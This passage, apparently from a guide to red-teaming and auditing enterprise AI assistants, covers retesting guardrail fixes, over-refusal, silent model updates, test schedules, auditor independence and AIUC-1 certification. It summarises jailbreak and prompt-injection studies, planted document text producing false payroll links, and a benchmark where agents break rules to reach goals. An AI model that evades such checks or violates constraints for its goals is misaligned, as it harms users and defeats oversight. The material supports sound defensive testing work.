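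Finally, the testers send harmless requests, because a guardrail can pass every attack test by refusing too much. An HR adviser may need a summary of a grievance that quotes the insults in full, and a stricter filter could block the request. *Enmo Safety* (2026) shows how to build this check into the repair. Its system proposed eight changes to the instructions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and accepted a change only if it passed tests for both unsafe behaviour and refusals of harmless requests. It accepted two. One cut harmless refusals from 33.3% to 26.7% with no change in unsafe behaviour, and the other cut unsafe behaviour from 1.1% to zero with no change in refusals. The system rejected two others that would have raised unsafe behaviour to 2.2% and 3.3%.

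The safety test had only 90 items, so the drop in the failure rate from 1.1% to zero is a single response. At one point the system rejected a change because a platform error had removed one item, and it counted 1 failure in 89 as worse than 1 in 90. A retest needs a margin for chance, agreed beforehand, or it will reject good repairs and accept useless ones.

Refusals can also distort the attack results. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 answered 91.0% of the attack prompts and Claude Fable 5 answered 56.1%. Under an attack that searches for better wordings as it goes, Fable 5 looked much stronger, with a success rate of 5.0% compared with 8.5% for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts that each model answered, the rates were nearly equal, at 9.7% and 10.1%. The bank's testers should therefore report how often the assistant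 answered before and after the repair.

Altogether, the retest of this one finding looks like this.

| Part of the retest | Messages |
|---|---|
| Three original wordings, 50 times each, on the old copy | 150 |
| The same on the repaired copy | 150 |
| Fifteen paraphrases, ten times each | 150 |
| Three nearby goals, ten wordings each, five times each | 150 |
| 150 harmless requests, on both copies | 300 |
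| **Total** | **900** |

That is 50% more than the 600 attempts in the original test, to check a single finding. A script can send the messages, but somebody has to write the paraphrases and read the flagged replies, which is hard to fit into the day or so that a retest often gets. The two repairs in code need far fewer messages to retest, which is another reason to prefer them.

### What makes a result out of date

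A successful retest describes the assistant on the day of the retest. Any of the following can make the result unreliable.

| What changes | How the old result can fail |
|---|---|
| Model version | The new version may resist some attacks better and others worse |
| System prompt | A line that makes the assistant more helpful may also make it easier to persuade |
| Documents | New files may carry planted text or the wrong access label |
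| Tools | An injection that could only change an answer can now trigger an action |
| Filters | A looser threshold lets old attacks through |
| Attack methods | The assistant stays the same, but attackers improve |

In the red-team study of Claude models, the same two kinds of attack succeeded in 5.76% of attempts on Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Fable 5 and 8.19% on its successor, Fable 5.1. A bank that moved from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 might have assumed that such a small version change was safe. The researchers used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may have inflated its rate. But a stronger attacker wouldn't explain why the search attack's success rate in the child-safety category fell from 10.17% on Fable 5 to 5.49% on Fable 5.1. The researchers recommend testing each version in each category of harm.

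*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios, in which an agent might break a rule to reach its goal. The violation rate fell in five families and rose in four. Most of the changes were small enough to be due to chance, but the rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8% for xAI's Grok and by 14.9 points for OpenAI's GPT.

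Other evidence points to more stability. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal behaviour varied less within a model family than between families. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, for example, the rate of unnecessary refusals rose only from 6.6% to 8.6%, and harmful replies stayed below 0.12%. But that study used fixed prompts, with no attacker trying to get round a refusal. The two results are compatible if updates change a model's resistance to pressure more than its response to plain requests. In that case, a bank that replays only plain requests after an update could miss the more important change.

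Owners may not know that the model has changed. Many providers offer an alias, a general model name that always points to their latest version. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documentation of nine providers. One DeepSeek alias pointed to ten successive releases over 19 months. Only two providers publish which version each alias currently points to, and only two flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes. None gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them is the one in the published safety evaluation. One person did the scoring, though a co-author checked the evidence, and the results cover only what providers disclose.

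A model's behaviour can change drastically under the same API name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of ChatGPT-5 from August and October that used the same name. In August, harmful behaviour in long conversations was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. Different people ran the two tests, but their results for the older ChatGPT-4o roughly agreed, so a difference in method is a less likely explanation.

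The bank chose a dated version, which should prevent this but may not be complete protection. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that used a dated version of GPT-4o to evaluate other agents' work. The effect under study was large in May 2026 but absent from all eight repeat runs in June. The researchers checked the version name and concluded that OpenAI must have updated the model silently. This is a single case, and a fault in the experiment might also explain eight results of exactly zero.

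Attack methods change even if the provider changes nothing. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), attacks that people devised in earlier contests now work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers then built an automated attacker that still got models to follow planted instructions. They tested the Gemini models without the models' external defences and planted only harmless instructions, so a success shows that text could steer the model but doesn't show that anyone could have done damage.

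### Annual tests, tests after changes and continuous tests

An annual test by people finds new kinds of weakness, such as the chains of flaws that Quarkslab followed to an administrator's account, but its result may describe the current assistant for only part of the year. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, estimated how often hosted models change. Every hour for over four months, they sent a single letter to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models, and recorded the probabilities each model gave to its possible first words. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers used a statistical test to identify lasting shifts. They found 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at the hosting company Fireworks and 0.8 at another host, Chutes.

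If changes arrive at random at those rates, the chance that an endpoint is still unchanged a year after a test is 11% at Fireworks and 45% at Chutes. After three months, the chances are 58% and 82%. This is a reasonable argument for the quarterly retests that the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents requires. The calculation is rough, because the method also detects harmless changes, such as different hardware, and these two hosts may not resemble the bank's provider.

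Testing at each change suits the problem better. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes an automatic gate that blocks a new model version until it passes the owner's own safety and performance tests. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for company systems, recommends testing model and prompt changes separately before combining them, because otherwise nobody can tell which one caused a failure. The gate works only for changes that the owner makes or knows about, so it misses unannounced updates.

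The gate also needs a rule for how much difference to tolerate. *RADE* (2026) suggests replaying a fixed set of requests and counting how many get a different type of outcome from the new version, such as an answer where the old version refused:

*D* = the probability that the old and new versions produce different outcomes for the same request.

Some outcomes will differ even when the model has not changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which two runs of the same model version differed 2.8% of the time in one comparison and 7.0% in another. If the bank replays 500 requests and 40 outcomes change (8%), a 5% background rate would account for about 25 of them. The bank should first measure its own background rate by running the old version twice. The share of changed outcomes also does not capture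 changes in the content of answers, because a reply with a false payroll link and a reply without one both count as "answered".

Continuous testing runs such checks on a schedule. ASAPP, which sells AI systems for customer service, screens its systems for more than 50 types of vulnerability and tracks the attack success rate for each model update, according to Help Net Security's *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems*. Scheduled testing can catch silent updates, and repeated runs are more likely to find rare attacks. If an attack works once in 1,000 tries, a single weekly run of 600 attempts has a 55% chance of missing it, while five weekly runs have a 5% chance. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the assistant stays the same for the five weeks. If it is updated, attempts made before the update no longer count toward the total.

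Sending the messages costs little, but reading the results takes time. With the judge and the reviewing model from the bank's test, each run of 600 attempts leaves about 27 transcripts for a person to read. At three minutes each, weekly runs take 70 hours of reading a year, nearly as much as the ten tester-days of the original test. The bank could save most of that time by using the method of Chauvin and colleagues as an alarm and running the full set only when it goes off. They estimate that hourly checks cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 to $332 for two older methods. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large gateway return the probabilities the method needs.

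Automated tests also miss many vulnerabilities. In Cobalt's survey of about 450 security professionals, 78% said that fully automated scanners had missed critical ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds*. The share of organisations relying entirely on automation fell from 29% to 9% in a year. Cobalt sells tests done by people, so it benefits from these findings, but the reported misses are consistent with the evidence on fixed attack lists.

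| Schedule | What it catches | What it costs the bank | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual test by people | New kinds of attack; chains through several systems | Ten tester-days | Anything that changes before the next test |
| Test at each change | Harm from a new model, prompt, filter or tool | About an hour and a half of reading per change, plus any new attacks | Silent updates; new attack methods |
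| Weekly automated test | Silent updates; slow increases in a success rate | About 70 hours of reading a year | Attacks that are not on its list |

The bank would do best to combine replays with human testing and base the amount of testing on what changed. A new line in the system prompt calls for a replay of the fixed set of attempts, but a new tool needs human testers because the fixed set contains no attempts to misuse it.

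If the same attacks run every week, whoever maintains the system prompt will see which ones succeed and adjust the wording until none do. The success rate can then reach zero while the assistant remains easy to break with other attacks. *RADE* recommends testing each update on fresh requests as well as the fixed set, and Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating tests and keeping some of them private. At the bank, the outside testers could write 30 new wordings each quarter and withhold them from the assistant's team until the results are in.

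## Who pays, who checks and who may rely on the report

The bank pays the testers, chose the firm and agreed the scope. It will read the draft before anyone else and can keep the final report to itself. This control does little harm when the bank only wants to know what to repair, because a lenient test would waste its own money. The arrangement is riskier when a vendor commissions a test to show to customers, because the vendor profits from a good result.

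### What the client controls

A testing firm has a reason to please its client, because a client that liked the last report can hire the firm again. The firm can please the client without writing anything false, by accepting a narrow scope, sending a less experienced tester or replaying a public list of attacks.

Client review of the draft is a harder case, because testers make mistakes that often only the client can spot. They might, for example, report that a bank's assistant leaked an HR document that the bank had already sent to all its staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, would let the audited company correct errors at set points and would include its objections and the auditors' answers in the final record. Without such a record, a reader can't tell whether the testers dropped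 a finding because it was wrong or because the client disliked it.

Control over publication is most harmful when the vendor has several reports to choose from. Suppose a weak assistant has a 30% chance of getting a clean result from one firm, and a strong one has a 90% chance. If the vendor commissions one test and the report is clean, a buyer who started at even odds should put the chance that the assistant is weak at 25%. If the vendor instead commissions up to three tests and shows only a clean one, a weak assistant has a 66% chance of getting a clean report, and a strong one is almost certain to. The buyer who sees the same clean report should then put the chance that the assistant is weak at 40%.

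Banks did something similar with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. They paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency would go to another (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*).

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The clearest experimental evidence that payment changes what auditors report comes from factories. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial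 regions. About half, chosen at random, moved to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking the measurements.
- An independent agency remeasured a random sample of readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Each reading had a 20% chance of a check.
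- From the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how accurate the checks showed them to be.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, often only just below it. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from honest firms replacing dishonest ones. The plants responded by cutting their emissions, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

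The old system already had safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years running, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. Yet plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. That was less than the cost of taking the readings, so presumably some auditors never took them. Gujarat made random assignment permanent in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and software now matches auditors to plants so that neither side can choose.

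Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, and there are good reasons to expect a smaller effect in penetration testing. The plants had to buy an audit and had little interest in its accuracy, whereas a bank that commissions a test to learn what to fix wants the testers to find flaws. A vendor whose customers demand a report is more like the plants. The bias would also take a different form, because a tester can favour a client by finding fewer flaws, without inventing a result. An auditor who invents a pollution reading risks exposure, since somebody else can measure the true value two weeks later.

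The researchers introduced all four changes together, so the trial can't show which ones mattered. A bank that lets its procurement department pick the testers has made only part of one change, so it shouldn't expect an 80% improvement.

Surprise checks could still work for assistants if the checkers write their own attacks. Suppose one firm reports that all 600 of its attempts failed, and a second firm succeeds nine times in 600 attempts against the same copy of the assistant. If both firms' attacks were equally good, each success would be equally likely to come from either firm, so the chance that all nine came from the second is 1 in 512. With only two successes, the chance is 1 in 4, which would not be evidence that the first firm was lax. These figures assume the successes are independent, so nine successes from a single wording would be much weaker evidence.

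### AIUC-1 as a certificate

The main attempt to turn such tests into a certificate is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, it has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. AIUC presents AIUC-1 as the equivalent for agents of SOC 2, a widely used audit of how service companies protect customer data.

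The controls combine documentation, settings and test attacks. AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to a Financial Stability Board consultation, gives the example of an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund. The agent's owner has to show which tools it may call, its transaction limits and a log of its calls. A separate test then tries to make the agent act without authority, read restricted data or make decisions outside its job.

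Schellman, the first firm AIUC authorised as an auditor, says in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) that certification usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps, works with the vendor to close them, and then attacks the agent, after which the auditor reviews the evidence. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation, says that auditors examine production code, configuration and logs. A certificate lasts 12 months, but according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, AIUC must repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep it valid.

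It is sensible for the vendor to close gaps before the attack, but the certificate then describes an agent prepared for this test. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* mentions more than 5,000 simulations. If 5,000 independent attempts all failed, the upper limit on the average success rate would be 0.06%. But Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) points out that many scenarios are versions of the same attack. If 200 of the simulations dealt with planted text in documents, the limit for that route would be 1.5% at best. A buyer also needs to know how many successful attacks AIUC tolerates before it refuses a certificate.

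Continued testing is the scheme's strongest feature, since most reports cover only one week of testing. But Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit and tells buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results. Mindgard found no published procedure for what happens when an agent fails a quarterly test.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that keeps a public registry of security certifications, lists AIUC-1 certificates as partner entries. One of them, *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025), covers a sales-coaching product. It gives the version of the standard and a date, 21 July 2025, and describes the scheme in general terms as quarterly red teaming and annual reviews. A buyer can use the entry to confirm that Alpharun obtained a certificate, but still has to ask the vendor which model, tools and data the testers covered.

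### Does AIUC bear the losses?

AIUC has several jobs in its own scheme, and the vendor makes some of the important choices.

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Write the standard and accredit the auditors | AIUC |
| Decide which agent to certify, and pick its auditor | The vendor |
| Find gaps and help to close them | AIUC |
| Attack the agent | AIUC |
| Review policies, code, settings and logs | The auditor |
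| Issue the certificate | AIUC |
| Design and price the insurance | AIUC |
| Pay insurance claims | A partner insurer |

Zeltser objects to three things. The standard does not define "AI agent", so vendors decide what counts as one and how much of it to submit. Vendors also choose their auditors, who compete for repeat business, as SOC 2 auditors have done by promising "fast and easy" audits. Most seriously, the same company writes the rules, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. Other schemes separate these roles more. External bodies accredit the certifiers for ISO 42001, the standard for managing AI, and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants governs SOC 2.

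AIUC's founders reply that the insurance keeps them honest, because they lose money when a certified agent causes a loss. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* argues more generally that insurers profit by measuring risk accurately, and notes that they funded Underwriters' Laboratories when electricity brought new fire hazards.

That argument is a good one for a company that pays the claims, but AIUC apparently doesn't pay them. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that traditional insurers back the policy, which covers data leaks and financial losses from invented answers. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing and so has its own interest in the market, says the partner insurer is liable for claims. AIUC earns commission, part of which may depend on how few losses the insured agents cause.

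Suppose certifying a weak agent would bring in $100,000 in fees and add $500,000 to expected claims. A company that paid the claims would lose $400,000 by being lenient, while one that only gave up commission worth a tenth of the extra claims would still gain $50,000. AIUC's reply therefore depends on the size of the commission at risk. It is also weaker for vendors that take the certificate and never buy the insurance. The example doesn't show that leniency would be profitable for AIUC, because the real figures are not public and its reputation is also at stake.

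Schellman says it works only as an assessor and sells its clients no advice. This separation is useful, but it covers the part of the process that relies least on attacks. In the part that resembles a penetration test, AIUC itself helps fix the agent and then tests whether the fixes hold.

### Proposals for stronger independence

*Frontier AI Auditing* covers the few companies that train the most capable models. Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels based on how much auditors verify for themselves. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks and relies heavily on the company's own statements, and they roughly estimate its cost at $300,000 to $600,000. At the third level, someone other than the audited company has to pay. Much of this, such as checking for undisclosed training runs, doesn't apply to a bank that rents its model, and a staff assistant would hardly justify the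 price.

Some of the rules would cost the bank almost nothing. The fee should not depend on the result, the testers should disclose any other work they do for the client, and no client should supply a material share of their income. Other professions treat about 10% or 15% as material. For a testing firm that earns $2 million a year, a $20,000 test is 1% of income, but a $300,000 contract to monitor the same bank's network is 15%. So the bank should check its other contracts with the testers before it worries about the fee for the test. Brundage and colleagues also want each report to state its level of assurance, which the report on a short test could do by listing what the testers accepted without checking.

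The disclosure rule is also worth applying to the proposal. Two of its many authors work at AIUC, which would benefit if insurers relied on audits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that AIUC also funds AVERI, the institute that lead author Miles Brundage founded.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose a protocol that suits company assistants, using an agent that checks invoices as their worked example. They grade an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor and target share, and who could have altered the evidence, and the lowest of the three grades counts. If the bank's testers use another vendor's model and their own scripts, their test would score roughly as follows.

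| Question | The bank's test | Grade | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the tester? | An outside firm that the bank chose and pays | 2 | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the tester |
| What do tester and assistant share? | At most a cloud host | 2 | Code, sharing no data path with the assistant, decides the important results |
| Who could alter the evidence? | Unsigned logs and ticket records on servers the bank controls | 1 | Signed records, with an outside witness |

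The overall grade is 1, below the 2 that the researchers provisionally suggest for high-risk systems. Signed records would raise it, but changing who pays would not. This is a useful correction to the usual focus on fees, although a commercial client has little reason to forge logs of a test it ordered to guide its own repairs.

The question about shared components matters because a tester's judging model may miss what the assistant's filter misses. If each misses a share *p* of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss

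*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

If each misses 10% of attacks (*p* = 10%), both miss 1% when their misses are unrelated and 10% when their misses always coincide. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, both miss about 5% of attacks, five times the rate for unrelated misses.

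In their model of a complete audit, an outside firm detects and reports 8.9% of the planted instructions that the agent missed if it uses the auditee's own model family, and 77.3% if it shares no learned components with the agent. These figures depend on inputs the researchers chose, and nobody has measured such rates in real audits. The researchers also acknowledge a weakness in their minimum rule, which is that a score of 2 for payment and a score of 2 for evidence may not represent equal protection.

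Kalkar and colleagues address payment most directly. They propose rules for independent verification organisations, which would be licensed to assess AI systems against set requirements. Most plans for such bodies focus on catastrophic risks at frontier developers, but the researchers want them to cover companies that adopt AI as well. Companies would pay into a compulsory fund, and the fund's administrator would choose and pay the evaluator. An evaluator could not sell repairs or advice to a company it assessed, which would rule out AIUC's current mix of helping and testing.

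The same fund would reserve money for repeat tests, much like the surprise checks in Gujarat. Evaluators could also conclude that they had too little evidence, so a company couldn't improve its result by withholding access. Each evaluation would produce a public statement of its scope, overall result and limitations.

None of this exists yet, and a compulsory fund would need a law. Kalkar and colleagues, who all belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, accept that the field lacks qualified evaluators and agreed ways to certify them. They also expect many uses of AI to need no independent evaluation. For example, a company might use the same model to screen job applicants and to draft emails, and only the screening might warrant evaluation.

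Banks could adopt this idea without a law. Ten banks that use the same vendor's assistant could share the cost of one test, choose the firm and write the scope. The vendor would need to grant access by contract but would no longer choose its own tester. The shared test would cover the vendor's guardrails, but each bank would still have to test its own documents and permissions.

### Bug bounties and unpaid research

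Some people attack assistants without a commission, either for a bounty or to publish what they find. The terms usually differ in these ways.

| | Commissioned test | Bug bounty | Unpaid outside research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | What the contract grants, often including settings and logs | Usually an ordinary account | An ordinary account |
| Legal permission | Written authorisation | The programme's published rules | Often none, and the attack may breach the terms of use |
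| Publication | The client decides | The programme's rules apply | The researcher decides, at some legal risk |
| Failed attempts | The contract can require a full record | Rarely public | Rarely public |

The public probably knows much of what it does about Comet because outside researchers were free to publish, and several did so long before the paid audit appeared. Perplexity raised the severity of ActiveFence's report only after the article came out, and a tester bound by confidentiality couldn't have applied that pressure.

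Ordinary accounts also have an advantage because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, special treatment spoils a test of measures that apply to whole accounts, such as message limits and the monitoring of suspicious users. The bank's test has this gap, because its testers worked without the message limit. Brundage and colleagues also argue for legal safe harbours, which are promises that good-faith researchers who follow established practice won't face legal action for breaking the terms of use. Without that protection, a careful lawyer would advise many researchers against testing.

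Bounties and unpaid research can't replace a commissioned test as evidence of resistance, because nobody knows how many people tried and failed. If a bounty brings in no reports, the assistant may be strong, the reward may be small, or nobody may have looked. Outsiders can't log in to the bank's staff assistant, so public bounties and unpaid outside research are hardly options there. The bank could instead reward employees for reporting weaknesses, with written permission and a rule against opening real colleagues' files. Thousands of people who know the bank's jargon would try wordings that two testers wouldn't think of.

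### What the law requires

The American laws that Kalkar and colleagues list do not require a company that merely deploys an assistant to commission an outside test. Illinois requires annual independent audits from 2028, but only of large frontier developers. California's SB 813 lets organisations apply for official status as verifiers but does not require anyone to use them, and a companion law makes AI auditors register with the state by 2029. Connecticut is setting up a voluntary pilot in which a company that passes can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases, so an assessment may help a deployer there in court.

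The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for transparency, human oversight and robustness according to how risky the use is. Mindgard notes that AIUC-1 certification does not by itself prove compliance. The Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to give information to companies that build those models into their own systems, which gives the bank a legal basis for questioning its provider. British guidance for public bodies recommends testing by people "independent from the AI project team", according to Ghanem and Al-Bander, who complain that it doesn't say how independent. Existing duties, such as those under privacy law and banking rules, still apply to a bank that uses an AI assistant.

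### Reading a report

Suppose the bank is considering replacing its assistant with a ready-made one, and the vendor sends a test report and an AIUC-1 certificate. The bank can work through these questions.

- Which configuration did the testers attack? The report should name the model version, instructions, tools, data sources and permissions. Zeltser warns that a vague scope such as "the agent" usually means that the certificate won't cover what the buyer will use. AIUC itself says that an assessment of the underlying model alone can't settle whether a particular deployment is under control.
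- Who chose the testers, and what else do they sell to the vendor? A long relationship is no proof of bias, but the bank should know about it.
- How many tests did the vendor order in the past two years? The bank should ask to see all of them, including any that the vendor stopped early.
- What did the testers leave out, and at whose request? If the vendor excluded planted text and the bank's assistant will read suppliers' leaflets, the report has no evidence on the bank's main risk.
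- How hard did they try? The bank needs the hours, the attempts per goal, whether the testers revised their attacks, and whether the same attacks worked on a copy with its guardrails switched off.
- Who decided that an attempt had failed? If a model did, somebody should have checked a sample of its verdicts, and the report should give the number of attempts without one.
- What rate of failure could the bank tolerate? It should settle this before it looks at the results. Fifty failed attempts can't exclude a success rate of 5%, which is far too high for payroll fraud and perhaps bearable for a rude joke.
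- What happened to each finding? "Resolved" should mean that somebody other than the person who made the repair attacked it again, with new wordings if the repair relies on a model's judgement.
- What has changed since the test? The bank can ask for the latest quarterly results and write into the contract that the vendor must announce changes to the model, prompts or tools.
- May the bank rely on the report? The testers' contract is with the vendor, and it may allow the bank to read the report without giving the bank any claim if the testers were careless. The bank should get written permission to rely on it, or treat it as background.

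AIUC recommends that an assessment's conclusion also name the remaining risks, the conditions for approval, the person accountable and the changes that would require a new assessment. Only the bank can name the accountable person. The testers can report how often the assistant showed a false payroll link, but they can't decide how many such links the bank's staff should have to tolerate.

A vendor may refuse to answer some of these questions, sometimes for good reason, since a full list of the wordings that worked would help attackers. It can still show the list to the bank under a confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and a buyer can do the same. The bank can also ask to send in its own testers before it signs.
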